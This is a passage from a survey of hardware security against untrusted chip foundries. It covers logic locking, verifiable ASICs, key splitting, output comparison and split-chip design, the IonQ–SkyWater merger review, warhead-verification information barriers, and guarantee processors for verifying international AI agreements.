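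Tan, Karri and colleagues, in *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security*, replied in 2020 to an early version of this critique. They accept that someone has read a key with a laser from a 28 nm FPGA, but doubt that this would work on the newest chips. The smallest spot a laser can distinguish is roughly

0.61 × wavelength / numerical aperture,

where numerical aperture measures how widely the lens gathers light. With a wavelength of 1,064 nm and an aperture of 3, the spot is about 200 nm across. At 7 nm and below, it would cover a cluster of gates whose signals are hard to separate. Designers can also pack the key gates tightly, or choose heavily doped silicon, which absorbs the light. Tan and colleagues add that locking is meant to protect a chip during manufacture, and that other anti-tamper measures should protect it afterwards.

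The reply is reasonable for advanced chips but less so for many defence chips. At 45 nm, a single register is more than 1,000 nm wide, several times the size of the laser spot. The limit on lasers does not apply to electron beams or to the altered masks. The division between manufacture and use is also hard to maintain when the foundry that makes the chip can later buy one.

Engels and colleagues concede that a major foundry might not risk its reputation and contracts for piracy. They worry more about the many smaller foundries that take prototypes and low-volume orders. Defence customers place such small orders, though their working chips are harder for an attacker to obtain.

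### Who uses it

DARPA has been the most visible backer of logic locking. It helped pay for Chakraborty and colleagues' survey and for the research on AppSAT, and it started a programme called Obfuscated Manufacturing of GPS to develop locks that protect against an untrusted foundry. Kenneth Plaks of DARPA co-wrote the 2019 overview by Shamsi and colleagues.

Mentor Graphics, a large supplier of chip-design software, launched a framework called TrustChain that supports locking and camouflaging, but no company is publicly known to sell a chip that relies on logic locking to protect against a dishonest foundry. A company that does so might have good reason not to disclose it, and Engels and colleagues note that academics know little about what chip companies want.

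A company that did want a lock would have trouble choosing one. Tan and colleagues found that researchers gave attacks from 1,000 seconds to 48 hours before declaring a lock safe. The researchers also used different key lengths and often reimplemented each other's schemes from incomplete descriptions. Blocks that a company might want to protect have 16,000 to 156,000 gates, far more than the usual test circuits.

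Tan and colleagues organised a contest in 2019 to allow a fairer comparison. One set of teams locked larger circuits and another tried to recover the keys. More than 40 experts took part, and people from DARPA, Boeing and IBM were among the judges, evaluators and other contributors. The main locks combined SFLL with random XOR gates, using 80 to 256 key bits in total. The organisers hoped the contest would grow into something like the public competitions that the US standards agency NIST runs to choose encryption methods.

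## Checking a chip instead of hiding its design

Split manufacturing and logic locking lose most of their value once the foundry works out what they hide. Some researchers instead assume that the foundry knows the whole design and may have altered the chip, and try to limit the harm an altered chip can do. Their methods do little to stop copying or overbuilding, but they can protect the chip's results or the secrets it handles.

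### A fast chip with a slow checker

A customer whose only trusted factory is decades out of date could have it make the whole chip and accept poor performance. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) proposes using that factory to make a checking chip instead. An advanced, untrusted foundry makes a fast chip, the prover, which computes each result and then answers a series of random challenges about it. The trusted factory makes a slow chip, the verifier, which sends the challenges and rejects the result if the answers are inconsistent. The idea goes back at least to 1991, when computer scientists imagined one reliable PC monitoring a group of supercomputers with untested hardware, in a passage quoted in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* (Walfish and Blumberg).

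Checking has to cost less than computing, or the slow chip might as well do the whole job. The team's system, Zebra, achieves this for computations written as layers of additions and multiplications, in which every number is a remainder after division by a large prime. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends the input, and the prover returns the output.
2. The verifier encodes the output as a polynomial and evaluates it at a random point. If any output number is wrong, this value will almost certainly differ from the correct one.
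3. The correct value is also a sum over the gates that produced the output. The prover has to show, in several rounds, that this sum equals the verifier's value.
4. This leaves a single claim about the numbers one layer further back. The two chips repeat step 3 for each layer until the claim concerns only the input, which the verifier can check by itself.

Suppose the sum in step 3 has four terms, *g*(0,0) + *g*(0,1) + *g*(1,0) + *g*(1,1), where *g*(*s*,*t*) = 2*s* + 3*t* + *st*. The total is 11, but a tampered prover returns 12. The verifier first requests the sum over *t* alone, as a formula in *s*. The correct formula, 5*s* + 3, gives 3 and 8 when *s* is 0 and 1. These add up to 11, which would expose the false total. The prover therefore sends a formula whose two values add up to 12, such as 6*s* + 3.

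The verifier now picks a random *s*, say 10. The false formula gives 63 and the correct one gives 53, so the prover has to support a new false claim, that *g*(10,0) + *g*(10,1) is 63. It sends 23*t* + 20, whose values at *t* = 0 and *t* = 1 add up to 63. The verifier picks *t* = 7, gets 181 from the formula, calculates that *g*(10,7) is 111, and rejects the result.

A cheating prover goes undetected only if a random number is one where the false and honest formulas agree, which here means 0. In Zebra the formulas are quadratic, so they agree at no more than two points. The verifier cannot calculate *g* alone, because *g* depends on numbers one layer back. The prover supplies those numbers, and the verifier checks them next.

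For a circuit with *d* layers of *G* gates and |*y*| output numbers, the chance of accepting a wrong result is less than

(log |*y*| + 5*d* log *G*) / *p*,

where *p* is the prime and the logarithms are to base 2. With 20 layers of 16,384 gates, as many outputs and a prime of about 2⁶¹, this is roughly 6 in 10¹⁶. The limit holds however much computing power the foundry builds into the prover, provided the prover cannot predict the challenges.

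### When the checker saves work

Wahby and colleagues designed both chips in detail but did not manufacture them. They estimated the resources the chips would need from synthesised circuits, simulations and standard rules for how circuits shrink, mostly for a 350 nm verifier and a 7 nm prover. In their data, one multiplication takes 220 nanojoules at 350 nm and 0.21 nanojoules at 45 nm, so a modern prover can do much extra work and still use little energy.

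They compared the pair of chips with a single 350 nm chip that does the whole computation. The first test was the number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform used in signal processing and some cryptography. Zebra roughly matched the single chip at 1,024 points and was two to three times better on larger transforms. At 8,192 points, the verifier's arithmetic used 17,000 microjoules and the prover's used 150. The second test was multiplication on an elliptic curve, a common step in agreeing on encryption keys. Zebra was about twice as good when it ran several hundred of these multiplications in parallel. Its advantage was clearer in energy than in chip area.

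Zebra therefore has an advantage when the computation consists of tens of thousands of additions and multiplications and the verifier's technology is more than a decade older than the prover's. It is at a disadvantage on comparisons, operations on single bits and ordinary fixed-width integers, which become very large when written as arithmetic on remainders. Zebra might suit the military radio's key exchange, but probably not a cipher that mostly shuffles bits. Even where it has an advantage, it uses orders of magnitude more resources than running the fast chip unchecked.

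The required gap also limits who would want Zebra. The paper gives the example of India, whose own factories then worked at 800 nm. The most advanced accredited American node, 12 nm, is only about a decade behind the 2 nm chips now in production, so a US defence customer would at best barely have the gap Zebra needs.

The verifier also needs fresh secret data for every run, and preparing that data takes more work than the computation. Zebra's designers assumed that a trusted party would prepare it in bulk for thousands of verifiers and deliver it on encrypted hard drives. At 10,000 runs a second, a 10-terabyte drive would last about a day. A year later, some of them called this assumption "preposterous".

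*Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) describes their next system, Giraffe, and includes the work of preparation in its accounting. Giraffe runs many copies of one computation on different inputs, so that a single preparation serves them all. It breaks even on energy at about 30 copies and handles computations 500 times larger than Zebra can on a chip of the same size. It also finds the parts of a program worth sending to the prover and leaves the rest to the trusted chip. It still needs arithmetic-heavy work and a wide technology gap.

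Proofs still take a lot of computation in other settings. In *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, Drean, Jepsen and Suh (2024) considered computing on encrypted data, which would hide the data from an untrusted chip. They put the overhead of proving such computations correct at up to seven orders of magnitude, and used a trusted processor to attest to the result instead. This doesn't help a customer who distrusts the factory that made the processor.

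With Zebra or Giraffe, the customer still has to trust the factory that makes the verifier, the people who assemble the system and prepare its secret data, and the design itself. If the design contains a backdoor, the prover will run it and correctly prove that it did. The prover also sees its inputs, so the assembler must shield it and connect it to nothing but the verifier. The prover can always stop responding, and although the verifier will notice, the customer will have no result.

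### Splitting a key among suppliers

A chip that holds a secret key can produce correct results and still leak the key. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes Myst, a system that protects the key by never putting all of it in one chip. Myst uses chips from several suppliers, and each chip holds a random share of the key.

Suppose the key is a number from 0 to 100 and three chips hold the shares 15, 60 and 68. The shares add up to 143, and the key is the remainder after dividing by 101, which is 42. An attacker who has the first two shares learns nothing about the key, because the third could be any number from 0 to 100.

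The chips can use the key without putting it together. In the encryption scheme that Myst uses, an encrypted message has two parts, *C*1 and *C*2, which are points on an elliptic curve. With shares *x*1, *x*2 and *x*3, the original message is

*M* = *C*2 − *x*1*C*1 − *x*2*C*1 − *x*3*C*1.

Each chip calculates its own term, and the computer that requested the decryption adds the terms to *C*2. Nobody can feasibly work out a chip's share from its term.

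The chips also create the key together. Each picks its share at random and derives a public value from it. These public values add up to the public key. A malicious chip could wait for the others' values and then choose one that makes the total match a private key its maker already knows. To prevent this, every chip first sends a hash, a short fingerprint that fixes its value without revealing it, and discloses the value only after receiving all the other hashes.

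The prototype is a circuit board with 120 smartcard chips in 40 groups of three, each group combining chips from different manufacturers. The board performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second. A decryption took about 119 milliseconds and a signature about 517, less than 1% longer than on a single chip, because the chips in a group work at the same time. Creating a key took about 0.3 seconds longer with three chips than with one. The prototype is too slow to encrypt a radio's traffic directly, but it would be fast enough to protect the long-term keys from which the radios derive their daily ones.

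All three chips in a group must take part, so the key stays secret even if two are compromised and working together. In a group of *t* chips where any *k* together can use the key, the key stays secret with up to *k* − 1 chips compromised and usable with up to *t* − *k* out of action. The prototype sets *k* equal to *t*, which gives the most secrecy but lets one malicious chip stop its group. The prototype has 40 groups for speed and to cover accidental failures. The extra groups do not help against sabotage, because each has chips from the same mix of suppliers, and a malicious supplier could stop them all.

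### The assumption that suppliers do not collude

Mavroudis and colleagues estimate the chance that a group of *k* chips from *k* foundries keeps its secret as

1 − *e*ᵏ,

where *e* is the chance that any one chip is compromised. If *e* is 10%, three chips give 99.9%. All three may even contain Trojans, as long as these do not all serve the same attacker.

The formula assumes that the compromises are independent. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that one event compromises every chip, such as a government ordering all the suppliers to cooperate. The chance of losing the key rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and adding more chips from those suppliers cannot bring it below 1%. The customer has no accepted way of estimating either figure. Independence is more plausible for smartcards, which several companies make in their own factories, than for 2 nm chips, which only three companies compete to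 make.

Every card also runs the same software. A flaw in it could expose all the shares at once, so the people who write and load it have to be trustworthy. Independent foundries protect against tampering during manufacture, but Mavroudis and colleagues point out that protecting against tampering during design also requires independent design houses.

### Comparing two chips

A customer can also have two foundries make the same chip, run both copies on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Airliners use a similar method to guard against breakdowns. The Boeing 777's flight computer, for example, takes a majority vote of three processors. With two chips, a small trusted circuit can raise an alarm or shut the system down when their outputs differ, but it cannot determine which chip is wrong.

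If the foundries do not collude, comparing the outputs of their chips catches a Trojan that changes the output, but not one that leaks a secret without changing it. For example, a Trojan in a radio chip could vary the chip's power consumption according to the bits of the encryption key, and anyone nearby with the right receiver could read them. The encrypted messages would still be correct, so the two chips' outputs would match. Adding the second chip increases the risk of a leak, because a chip from another foundry then also holds the whole key.

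The table assumes that each chip has an independent 10% chance of being malicious.

| Arrangement | Chance the key can leak | Chance someone can stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 10% | 10% |
| Two copies, outputs compared | 19% | 19% |
| Three key shares, all needed | 0.1% | 27% |
| Three key shares, any two enough | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Many encryption and signature schemes also use a fresh random number each time, so two correctly made chips would produce different outputs. The customer has to supply both with the same random numbers from a trusted source. A chip that generated its own could be built to pick numbers that reveal the key to someone who knows what to look for.

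Disagreements can also have innocent causes. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) cites studies of large computer fleets in which about one processor core in a thousand silently returned wrong arithmetic. Comparison would catch these faults, but an operator who sees occasional mismatches may come to treat them all as defects and overlook a Trojan that acts rarely.

Comparing chips from two foundries cannot reveal a problem in the design they share. Suppose the radio's design software, or a licensed block, contains a change that makes the final AND gate ignore the operator's code. Both foundries would faithfully build chips that accept the wrong code. To catch the change, the customer would need two designs by separate teams, without shared blocks and preferably with different software, which would cost far more than a second set of masks. *Verifying International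 Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore treats a backdoor in the design as a separate problem from a chip that does not match its design.

Owners of licensed blocks often refuse to show their designs. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) describes a way for an owner to prove that a hidden block computes the same function as an agreed specification. The proof covers all inputs, whereas ordinary simulation can miss a Trojan with a rare trigger. The customer would still have to check that the foundry built the proven design and that the specification has no backdoor.

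### Using a single foundry

A customer with only one available foundry cannot rely on suppliers staying independent. *Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) proposes a scheme that relies on testing instead. Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues built a version of it, described in *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers* (2018).

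A small trusted circuit, called the master, splits each input into three shares and sends one to each of three untrusted chips. The chips compute on the shares and communicate only through the master. Each chip receives only random-looking numbers, so an attacker cannot trigger a Trojan by sending the system a special message.

A Trojan could still count operations and act after the millionth. To counter this, a trusted tester first runs each chip a secret, random number of times, up to some limit *t*. The chip cannot distinguish tests from real use, so a Trojan has to act at a moment chosen blindly. The customer then uses the system only *n* times, where *n* is much smaller than *t*, and a Trojan that acts at any other time either fails a test or never acts at all. With *λ* groups of three chips and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong output is at most

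(4*n*/*t*) to the power *λ*/2, with *λ*/2 rounded up.

Bronchain and colleagues built one group from commercial FPGAs for $120, including the master, and it encrypted 2.3 million bits a second. They calculated that after a week of testing, a full system of 13 groups costing $640 could encrypt a billion bits with a 2⁻⁸⁹ chance of error. That figure seems to assume the twentyfold faster connections they hoped to add. At the measured speed, the formula gives about 2⁻⁵⁹, which is still negligible.

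The limit on use is a more serious drawback, since at the measured speed the system would use up its billion-bit limit in about seven minutes. That might be acceptable for a device that encrypts a few short, vital messages. The guarantee also covers only Trojans that work through the chip's normal inputs and outputs, not those that leak information through radio signals or power consumption.

In return, the customer can buy every untrusted chip from one hostile manufacturer. The customer has to trust only the design, the tester and the master. The master needs a few hundred gates, about a tenth as many as the smallest published circuits for AES, the standard cipher. An old factory could make a circuit that small, and an inspector could plausibly check it under a microscope.

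### Keeping the secrets on an older chip

All these schemes need special mathematics or many chips. A simpler approach is to put the sensitive functions on a chip from an old, trusted factory and add a faster chip from a modern, untrusted one. This is similar to the stacked chips that Kastner and colleagues proposed. Sweeney, Pagliarini and Pileggi wrote a program that decides which chip each function should go on (*Securing Digital Systems via Split-Chip Obfuscation*, 2020). Their work received funding from DARPA's GPS obfuscation programme.

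The designer gives each module a sensitivity score and sets limits on speed, power, area and traffic between the chips. The program can put a module on the trusted chip, on the untrusted chip, or on the untrusted chip with one of two kinds of locking. It searches for the arrangement that exposes the least sensitive material within those limits.

Sweeney and colleagues tried this approach on a 16-module system with a GPS receiver, encryption circuits and a processor, using a 45 nm process for the trusted chip and a 16 nm process for the untrusted one. When the system had to perform as well as the original single chip, every module had to stay on the untrusted chip. When they allowed slower encryption circuits, higher power use and longer delays in the GPS section, several of the most sensitive modules could move to the trusted chip. When they also allowed a somewhat slower processor, every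 module was either on the trusted chip or locked.

The locked modules are much less secure than the others, given how often attackers have recovered locking keys. Sweeney and colleagues say that the program's vulnerability score only ranks arrangements, and that the method's only hard guarantee is that the untrusted foundry never gets the trusted chip's netlist. Pagliarini, Sweeney and colleagues (2021) returned to the approach in *Split-Chip Design to Prevent IP Reverse Engineering*.

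This would suit the radio quite well. The trusted chip could take in the operator's voice, encrypt it and pass only encrypted data to the fast chip, which would prepare the signal for the antenna. A Trojan in the fast chip could jam the radio or reveal its position, but it could not read the messages or the key. The designers would have to send the microphone's signal to the trusted chip first, because the arrangement would be pointless if the fast chip handled unencrypted voice. The customer has to trust the older factory and both designs. If the older factory is honest, the customer doesn't also have to assume that the two factories won't collude.

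Other designs rely on a trusted interposer, the part that joins several chips. Using the interposer only to hide the wiring gives weak protection: *Reverse Engineering for 2.5D Split Manufactured ICs* (Wang, Wu and Gupta) reports a SAT-based attack that recovered all the missing wires between modules. *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2019) instead adds active circuits to the interposer to control traffic between untrusted chips. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (2021) extends this to processors that share memory. Its interposer checks every message as it leaves a chip and blocks attempts to read, forge or divert data without permission. These checks cover only which chip may send what to where, so a wrong answer sent through a permitted channel would pass them.

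## Whether rivals could share a foundry

A customer who checks an untrusted chip still relies on something trusted, such as an old factory, an honest tester or suppliers who do not collude. Two hostile states that want to rely on the same chip may have nothing they both trust, because each will suspect any factory the other controls.

Arms-control researchers have worked on a version of this problem for decades. When one state, the host, agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads, another, the inspector, wants to check that the warheads are real. Radiation readings could confirm this, but they would also reveal how the weapon is built. Researchers have therefore tried to build an "information barrier", a device that takes the readings, analyses them internally and displays only a pass or a fail.

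### What each side needs to know

The host has to be sure that the device does not leak the readings, while the inspector has to be sure that a pass is genuine and that the host has not hidden a switch in the electronics. Alexander Glaser, one of the researchers, says in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a state which owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the site "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". Kütt and Glaser write in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019) that thirty years of work had not produced a device that satisfied both sides.

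Each side therefore needs to read the chip's whole design and check that it has no backdoor. It then needs proof that the finished chip matches that design, and that the other side did not alter the chip in the factory or swap it later.

Who will operate the chip also matters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a state can buy the hardware it operates itself from suppliers it trusts, and gives the US Trusted Foundry programme as an example. This would be fine for a computer in Washington that analyses inspection data, but not for a device inside a Russian warhead facility, where the host would worry about what an American chip was recording.

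### Why the earlier methods do not transfer

The Pentagon trusts foundries accredited by DMEA because their staff are American citizens cleared by the American government. Russia or China would worry about using those foundries for the same reason.

Since December 2023, China's Information Technology Security Evaluation Center has published lists of "safe and reliable" processors for government computers. The first list had 18 processors, all from Chinese companies, including Huawei and Phytium. The Chinese lists approve particular products, whereas DMEA accredits suppliers. Under both schemes, a government learns which of its own country's companies to buy from, but a foreign rival gets no evidence it could check.

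Split manufacturing needs a finishing factory that both rivals trust, because the finisher receives the wafers and can work out the whole circuit. If the rivals could agree on such a factory and an older node was good enough, they would probably do better to have it make the entire chip.

Logic locking requires someone to hold the key, and the holder could refuse to activate the other side's chips. If the rivals divided the key between them, each could block the other, and they still would not know whether the foundry had altered the circuit.

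Splitting and locking also work by keeping part of the design secret, while rivals need all of it to be open. An inspector who found a locked block in the host's device would reasonably suspect that it contained a backdoor. Even *k*-security, which assumes that the attacker has the full netlist, depends on hiding wires from one of the factories.

### A neutral foundry

The rivals could use a commercial foundry that belongs to neither of them. TSMC already makes chips for companies that compete with one another, and it would lose their business if it let one see another's designs.

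But every foundry must obey some government. TSMC and Samsung are not American, yet both have paused some shipments to Chinese customers because of US export rules. A Chinese official would presumably remember this when deciding whether to rely on a chip from either company. A foundry in a smaller country might have fewer political ties, but a large state could pressure it more easily.

A neutral foundry can also be bought by one of the rivals it serves, as happened in 2026.

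### IonQ buys SkyWater

SkyWater is an American foundry with DMEA accreditation. Besides its defence work, it develops and makes chips for companies trying to build quantum computers, which could solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers. Each company is pursuing a different design, so SkyWater learns a good deal about its customers' plans.

One of the customers, IonQ, announced on 26 January 2026 that it would buy SkyWater. WilmerHale's *The FTC's Decision to Close Its Investigation in IonQ/SkyWater* gives the price as $1.8 billion. IonQ advertised the deal as a way to secure "access to a Trusted U.S. foundry".

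The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which reviews mergers in the United States, investigated IonQ's merger with SkyWater. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026) identified two dangers. IonQ could delay or refuse its rivals' orders, and it could read the confidential technical information they had given SkyWater.

Semafor reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, privately urged Ferguson to make IonQ guarantee its competitors continued access to SkyWater. The US government had taken stakes in some of those competitors.

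FTC staff spent months negotiating an order, and IonQ agreed to its terms:

- SkyWater would give IonQ's rivals fair and equal access to its chips and facilities.
- An information barrier would stop key employees from working on both IonQ's projects and its rivals'.
- An outside monitor would check that the company complied.
- SkyWater would help any customer that wanted to move to another foundry.
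- Customers could take disputes to arbitration, and whistleblowers would have protection.
- IonQ would notify the FTC before buying another foundry within a set period.

The order needed a majority of the commissioners. The FTC normally has five, but President Trump had fired two Democrats and a Republican had left, so only Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, remained. Ferguson voted for the order and Meador refused to support it. With the vote tied, the FTC ended its review on 28 July, and the deal closed on 31 July without conditions.

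Ferguson thought the danger was serious but temporary. An abrupt move to another foundry could set a competitor's project back by many months, but in the longer run competitors could use other foundries, including two that the government was helping to pay for. He wanted the order to protect them until they could switch. He did not want to block the merger, because it would probably help IonQ develop its computers faster, and because courts rarely side with the government in such cases. Since 2017 the government had gone to court against five mergers between a supplier and a customer and lost all but one.

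Meador (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, agreed that the FTC should not sue but thought the evidence too weak to justify an order either. He gave four reasons:

- SkyWater had only eight customers at the end of 2025, so IonQ could cut off only a small part of the industry. The share was far below the 50% at which official guidelines presume harm.
- Quantum companies did not need SkyWater in order to compete. They could use other foundries or make their own chips.
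- Any harm would be brief, and customers could protect themselves through their contracts.
- The government was investing heavily in the industry, including about $2 billion for nine companies, among them the foundry operators GlobalFoundries and IBM.

He added that IonQ had good reason to keep SkyWater open to everyone, because a foundry that can serve many kinds of quantum computer is more valuable.

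Law360's *FTC IonQ Review Unearths A Divide In Vertical Merger Remedy* (2026) attributes the split mainly to how much evidence each commissioner required. Meador may well have been right about the law, which addresses harm to competition across a market. But his figures would do little to reassure a company halfway through developing a chip at SkyWater, and the new foundries will take years to build. SkyWater's chief executive said the company "remains fully committed" to all its foundry customers, according to The Quantum Insider's *IonQ Completes Acquisition of SkyWater Technology*. Without the order, customers have to rely on that promise and any protections in their contracts.

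DMEA accreditation helps keep a design from people without clearance. It was not designed for rivals sharing a foundry, and it does not require the foundry to treat its customers equally or stay independent of them.

Commercial rivals are in a much better position than hostile states. They are subject to the same courts and regulators, they can sue over a broken contract, and most can eventually move to another foundry. IonQ also earns money by serving its rivals. The FTC was concerned about delay and lost secrets, and neither commissioner suggested that SkyWater might sabotage a competitor's chips. A state that relied on a foundry under its enemy's control might discover sabotage only in a war, and no court could compensate it. The safeguards for SkyWater's customers failed by one vote even though IonQ had accepted them, and two hostile states would have no regulator to impose any.

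### Processors older than the dispute

Kütt and Glaser avoided the need for a trusted foundry by building their information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s, when nobody could have known that it might one day be used to inspect warheads, so it is very unlikely that anyone built in a backdoor for that purpose.

The 6502 is also small enough to check. It has 4,237 transistors, and its 8-micron process is hundreds of times coarser than a 28 nm one. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, drawn its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. The inspection software is about 4,000 bytes long, so experts from both sides could read all of it.

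The device first measures a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one the inspector has picked at random from a missile. It sorts the gamma rays by energy into 12 bins and stores the counts as a template. It then measures each warhead due for dismantling and calculates

χ² = the sum over the 12 bins of (*M* − *T*)² / *T*,

where *M* is the new count in a bin and *T* is the count in the template. A small total means that the two objects give off similar radiation. The two states would have to negotiate the highest total that counts as a pass.

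For the test, Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt source to stand in for the genuine warhead and added a weak caesium source to make the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of scores were clearly different. Each measurement took two or three minutes.

The 6502 is an old design, but companies still make it, and a state could put a doctored version in an old package. Kütt and Glaser suggest examining the chips with an X-ray microscope or finding a way to prove their age. They also had to build two new circuit boards to connect the detector, and a host could hide a switch on them. The stored template is also a secret that the device has to protect.

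In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) send neutrons through the object and count only those within certain energy ranges, using a circuit of separate analogue parts instead of a processor. This is a proof of concept, but such parts should be easier to inspect than the inside of a chip.

There is currently no treaty under which either device could be used. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) reports that no nuclear arms control agreement has been in force since New START, the last such agreement between the United States and Russia, expired.

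Old or very simple electronics work well for small tasks. The Apple IIe can record at most about 20,000 gamma rays a second. A device monitoring the data passing through a modern AI chip would need to be many thousands of times faster, so the rivals would have to make a new chip.

### A chip for agreements on AI

States that agreed to limit the development of artificial intelligence would want to know what each other's AI chips were doing, but not to expose their own models and data. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, doubt that the major powers could find a third party they would all trust to inspect the chips. They propose that a device, the flexHEG, do the inspecting instead.

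A flexHEG seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure together with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can then sign a statement about the AI chip's work. For example, it could confirm that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its signing key.

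*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a version that does not depend on trusting the inside of the AI chip, which makes the foundry problem smaller. The rivals could keep buying AI chips from their usual suppliers and share only the production of the guarantee processor and the enclosure. The guarantee processor would be a much simpler chip and might not need the newest node. The AI chip could still cause some problems. For instance, if its designer understated its speed, inspectors might underestimate how much computation a data centre could do, so they would have to measure a few chips themselves.

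The rivals would first have to agree on a design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think a suspicious state might reject any existing design, even a public one. They mention long-standing speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They propose that experts from all sides design the device together and justify every choice. They expect this to be harder for the enclosure than for the processor, because nobody can prove mathematically that an enclosure will resist tampering.

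The two sides must also settle who can change the device's software. A chip's designer normally signs the updates, so one state with that power could rewrite the software after everyone had inspected the hardware. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from several states to change the device's rules.

### A jointly staffed production line

Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body supervise the factory that makes the guarantee processors, with at least one person from each major bloc on site at all times. Machines would be locked to the agreed design, and switching to another would require the body's permission. The chips would go to randomly chosen testing sites not run by the manufacturer, travel in tamper-evident packaging, and be randomly mixed before reaching customers, so an attacker who corrupted one batch could not choose which customer received it.

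The INF treaty, a 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, is a partial precedent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how inspectors continuously monitored former missile factories. They could weigh and scan the vehicles that left but could not enter the vehicles or the factories. A shared chip line would require much more openness.

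*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspecting chip factories as highly feasible within a year. This seems plausible for checking how many chips a factory makes and where they go, but not for finding a Trojan, because someone watching a machine cannot see what pattern it is printing on the wafer.

The inspectors would have to pay particular attention to the step between the design file and the masks. If someone altered the layout there, as the attacker did in Perez and Pagliarini's experiment, the factory could then make the altered chip in full view of both sides. The rivals could compare the file that reaches the mask maker with the one they agreed on. But foundries routinely adjust the shapes in a layout so that they print correctly, so the final mask data would not match the agreed file exactly. Both sides would need to understand these adjustments,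 which foundries keep secret.

If the shared line were on one rival's territory, that state could also expel the other's staff and keep the factory. An older process would make this less of a problem, since a rival would have less to learn from it and less to gain by seizing the line.

### One chip from each side

Rivals who cannot share a factory could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification, and every device would contain both. In the version Aarne and Petrie describe, the device shuts down if the two chips produce different outputs. Neither side could then use a backdoor in its chip to sign a false statement, because the other side's chip would produce a different output. Other countries could also trust the device if they believed the two sides would not collude.

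The second chip might raise the cost of the security features from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost, which Aarne and Petrie consider affordable. They offer these figures only as an illustration.

This arrangement suits rivals better than an ordinary customer, because hostile states have strong reasons not to collude, while a customer who buys from two foundries has to hope that they don't. But comparing outputs does not stop either chip from leaking the data it processes, and each side could shut down the other's AI chips by making its own processor give outputs that don't match. A state might not want to give its enemy that power over its data centres.

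Both sides must also trust the circuit that compares the outputs. It could be very simple, perhaps simpler than a 6502, so the rivals could make it in an old process and examine it thoroughly. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

### Destroying a random sample

No matter how the rivals make the chips, they can choose some at random, take them apart and compare them with the agreed design. Each side can do this in its own laboratory, so neither has to trust the other's equipment.

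Suppose someone has altered 5% of the chips. If inspectors examine 60, the chance that at least one of them is an altered chip is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

The result is nearly the same for a batch of ten thousand chips or ten million, so a small sample is enough to catch large-scale cheating. But it would probably miss a single altered chip. In a batch of 1,000, a sample of 60 would include that chip only 6% of the time, and inspectors would have to destroy 950 chips to have a 95% chance of finding it.

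Aarne and Petrie propose examining about one device in 1,000. If *n* devices are altered, the chance of picking at least one of them is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The last column of the table assumes that inspectors recognise an altered chip only half the time.

| Altered devices | Chance of discovery if inspectors always recognise the change | Chance if they recognise it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
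| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 92% |

The value of sampling therefore depends on what a cheat wants to do. Secretly training a large model would take thousands of altered devices, and inspectors would probably find one. Stealing a powerful model might take only one altered device, which inspectors would almost certainly miss.

Neither side should be able to predict the sample. The two sides could number the finished chips, and each could then choose a secret number and publish only its hash. Once both hashes are public, the sides reveal their numbers, which together determine which chips to destroy. The choice is random as long as at least one side picked its number at random.

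Sampling chips at the factory cannot show what happens to them later. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) therefore suggests that inspectors also visit data centres, pick random chips by serial number and check them for tampering.

Taking apart a modern chip is slow because the chip can have up to 100 layers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests stripping many copies at once, each down to a different layer, and scanning only the parts that matter for security. This saves time but uses up more chips and needs more equipment. The inspectors must also check that the layout they find corresponds to the agreed circuit, and that the circuit itself has no backdoor.

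All these calculations depend on whether inspectors can recognise an altered chip. In 2023 Puschner and others tested this on four chips, made at nodes from 90 nm to 28 nm, by comparing microscope images with design files in which they had changed a few gates. They found every change for the three older chips but missed some for the 28 nm one. Steffen Becker, a team member, suggested in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that machine learning could probably find those too.

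Later work on the same images is less encouraging. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, developed a better method of comparison that detected all of the original changes. But at all four nodes they also found gates that perform different functions but look the same in the images. They used such gates to design a small-processor backdoor that this kind of inspection would not reveal, however large the sample.

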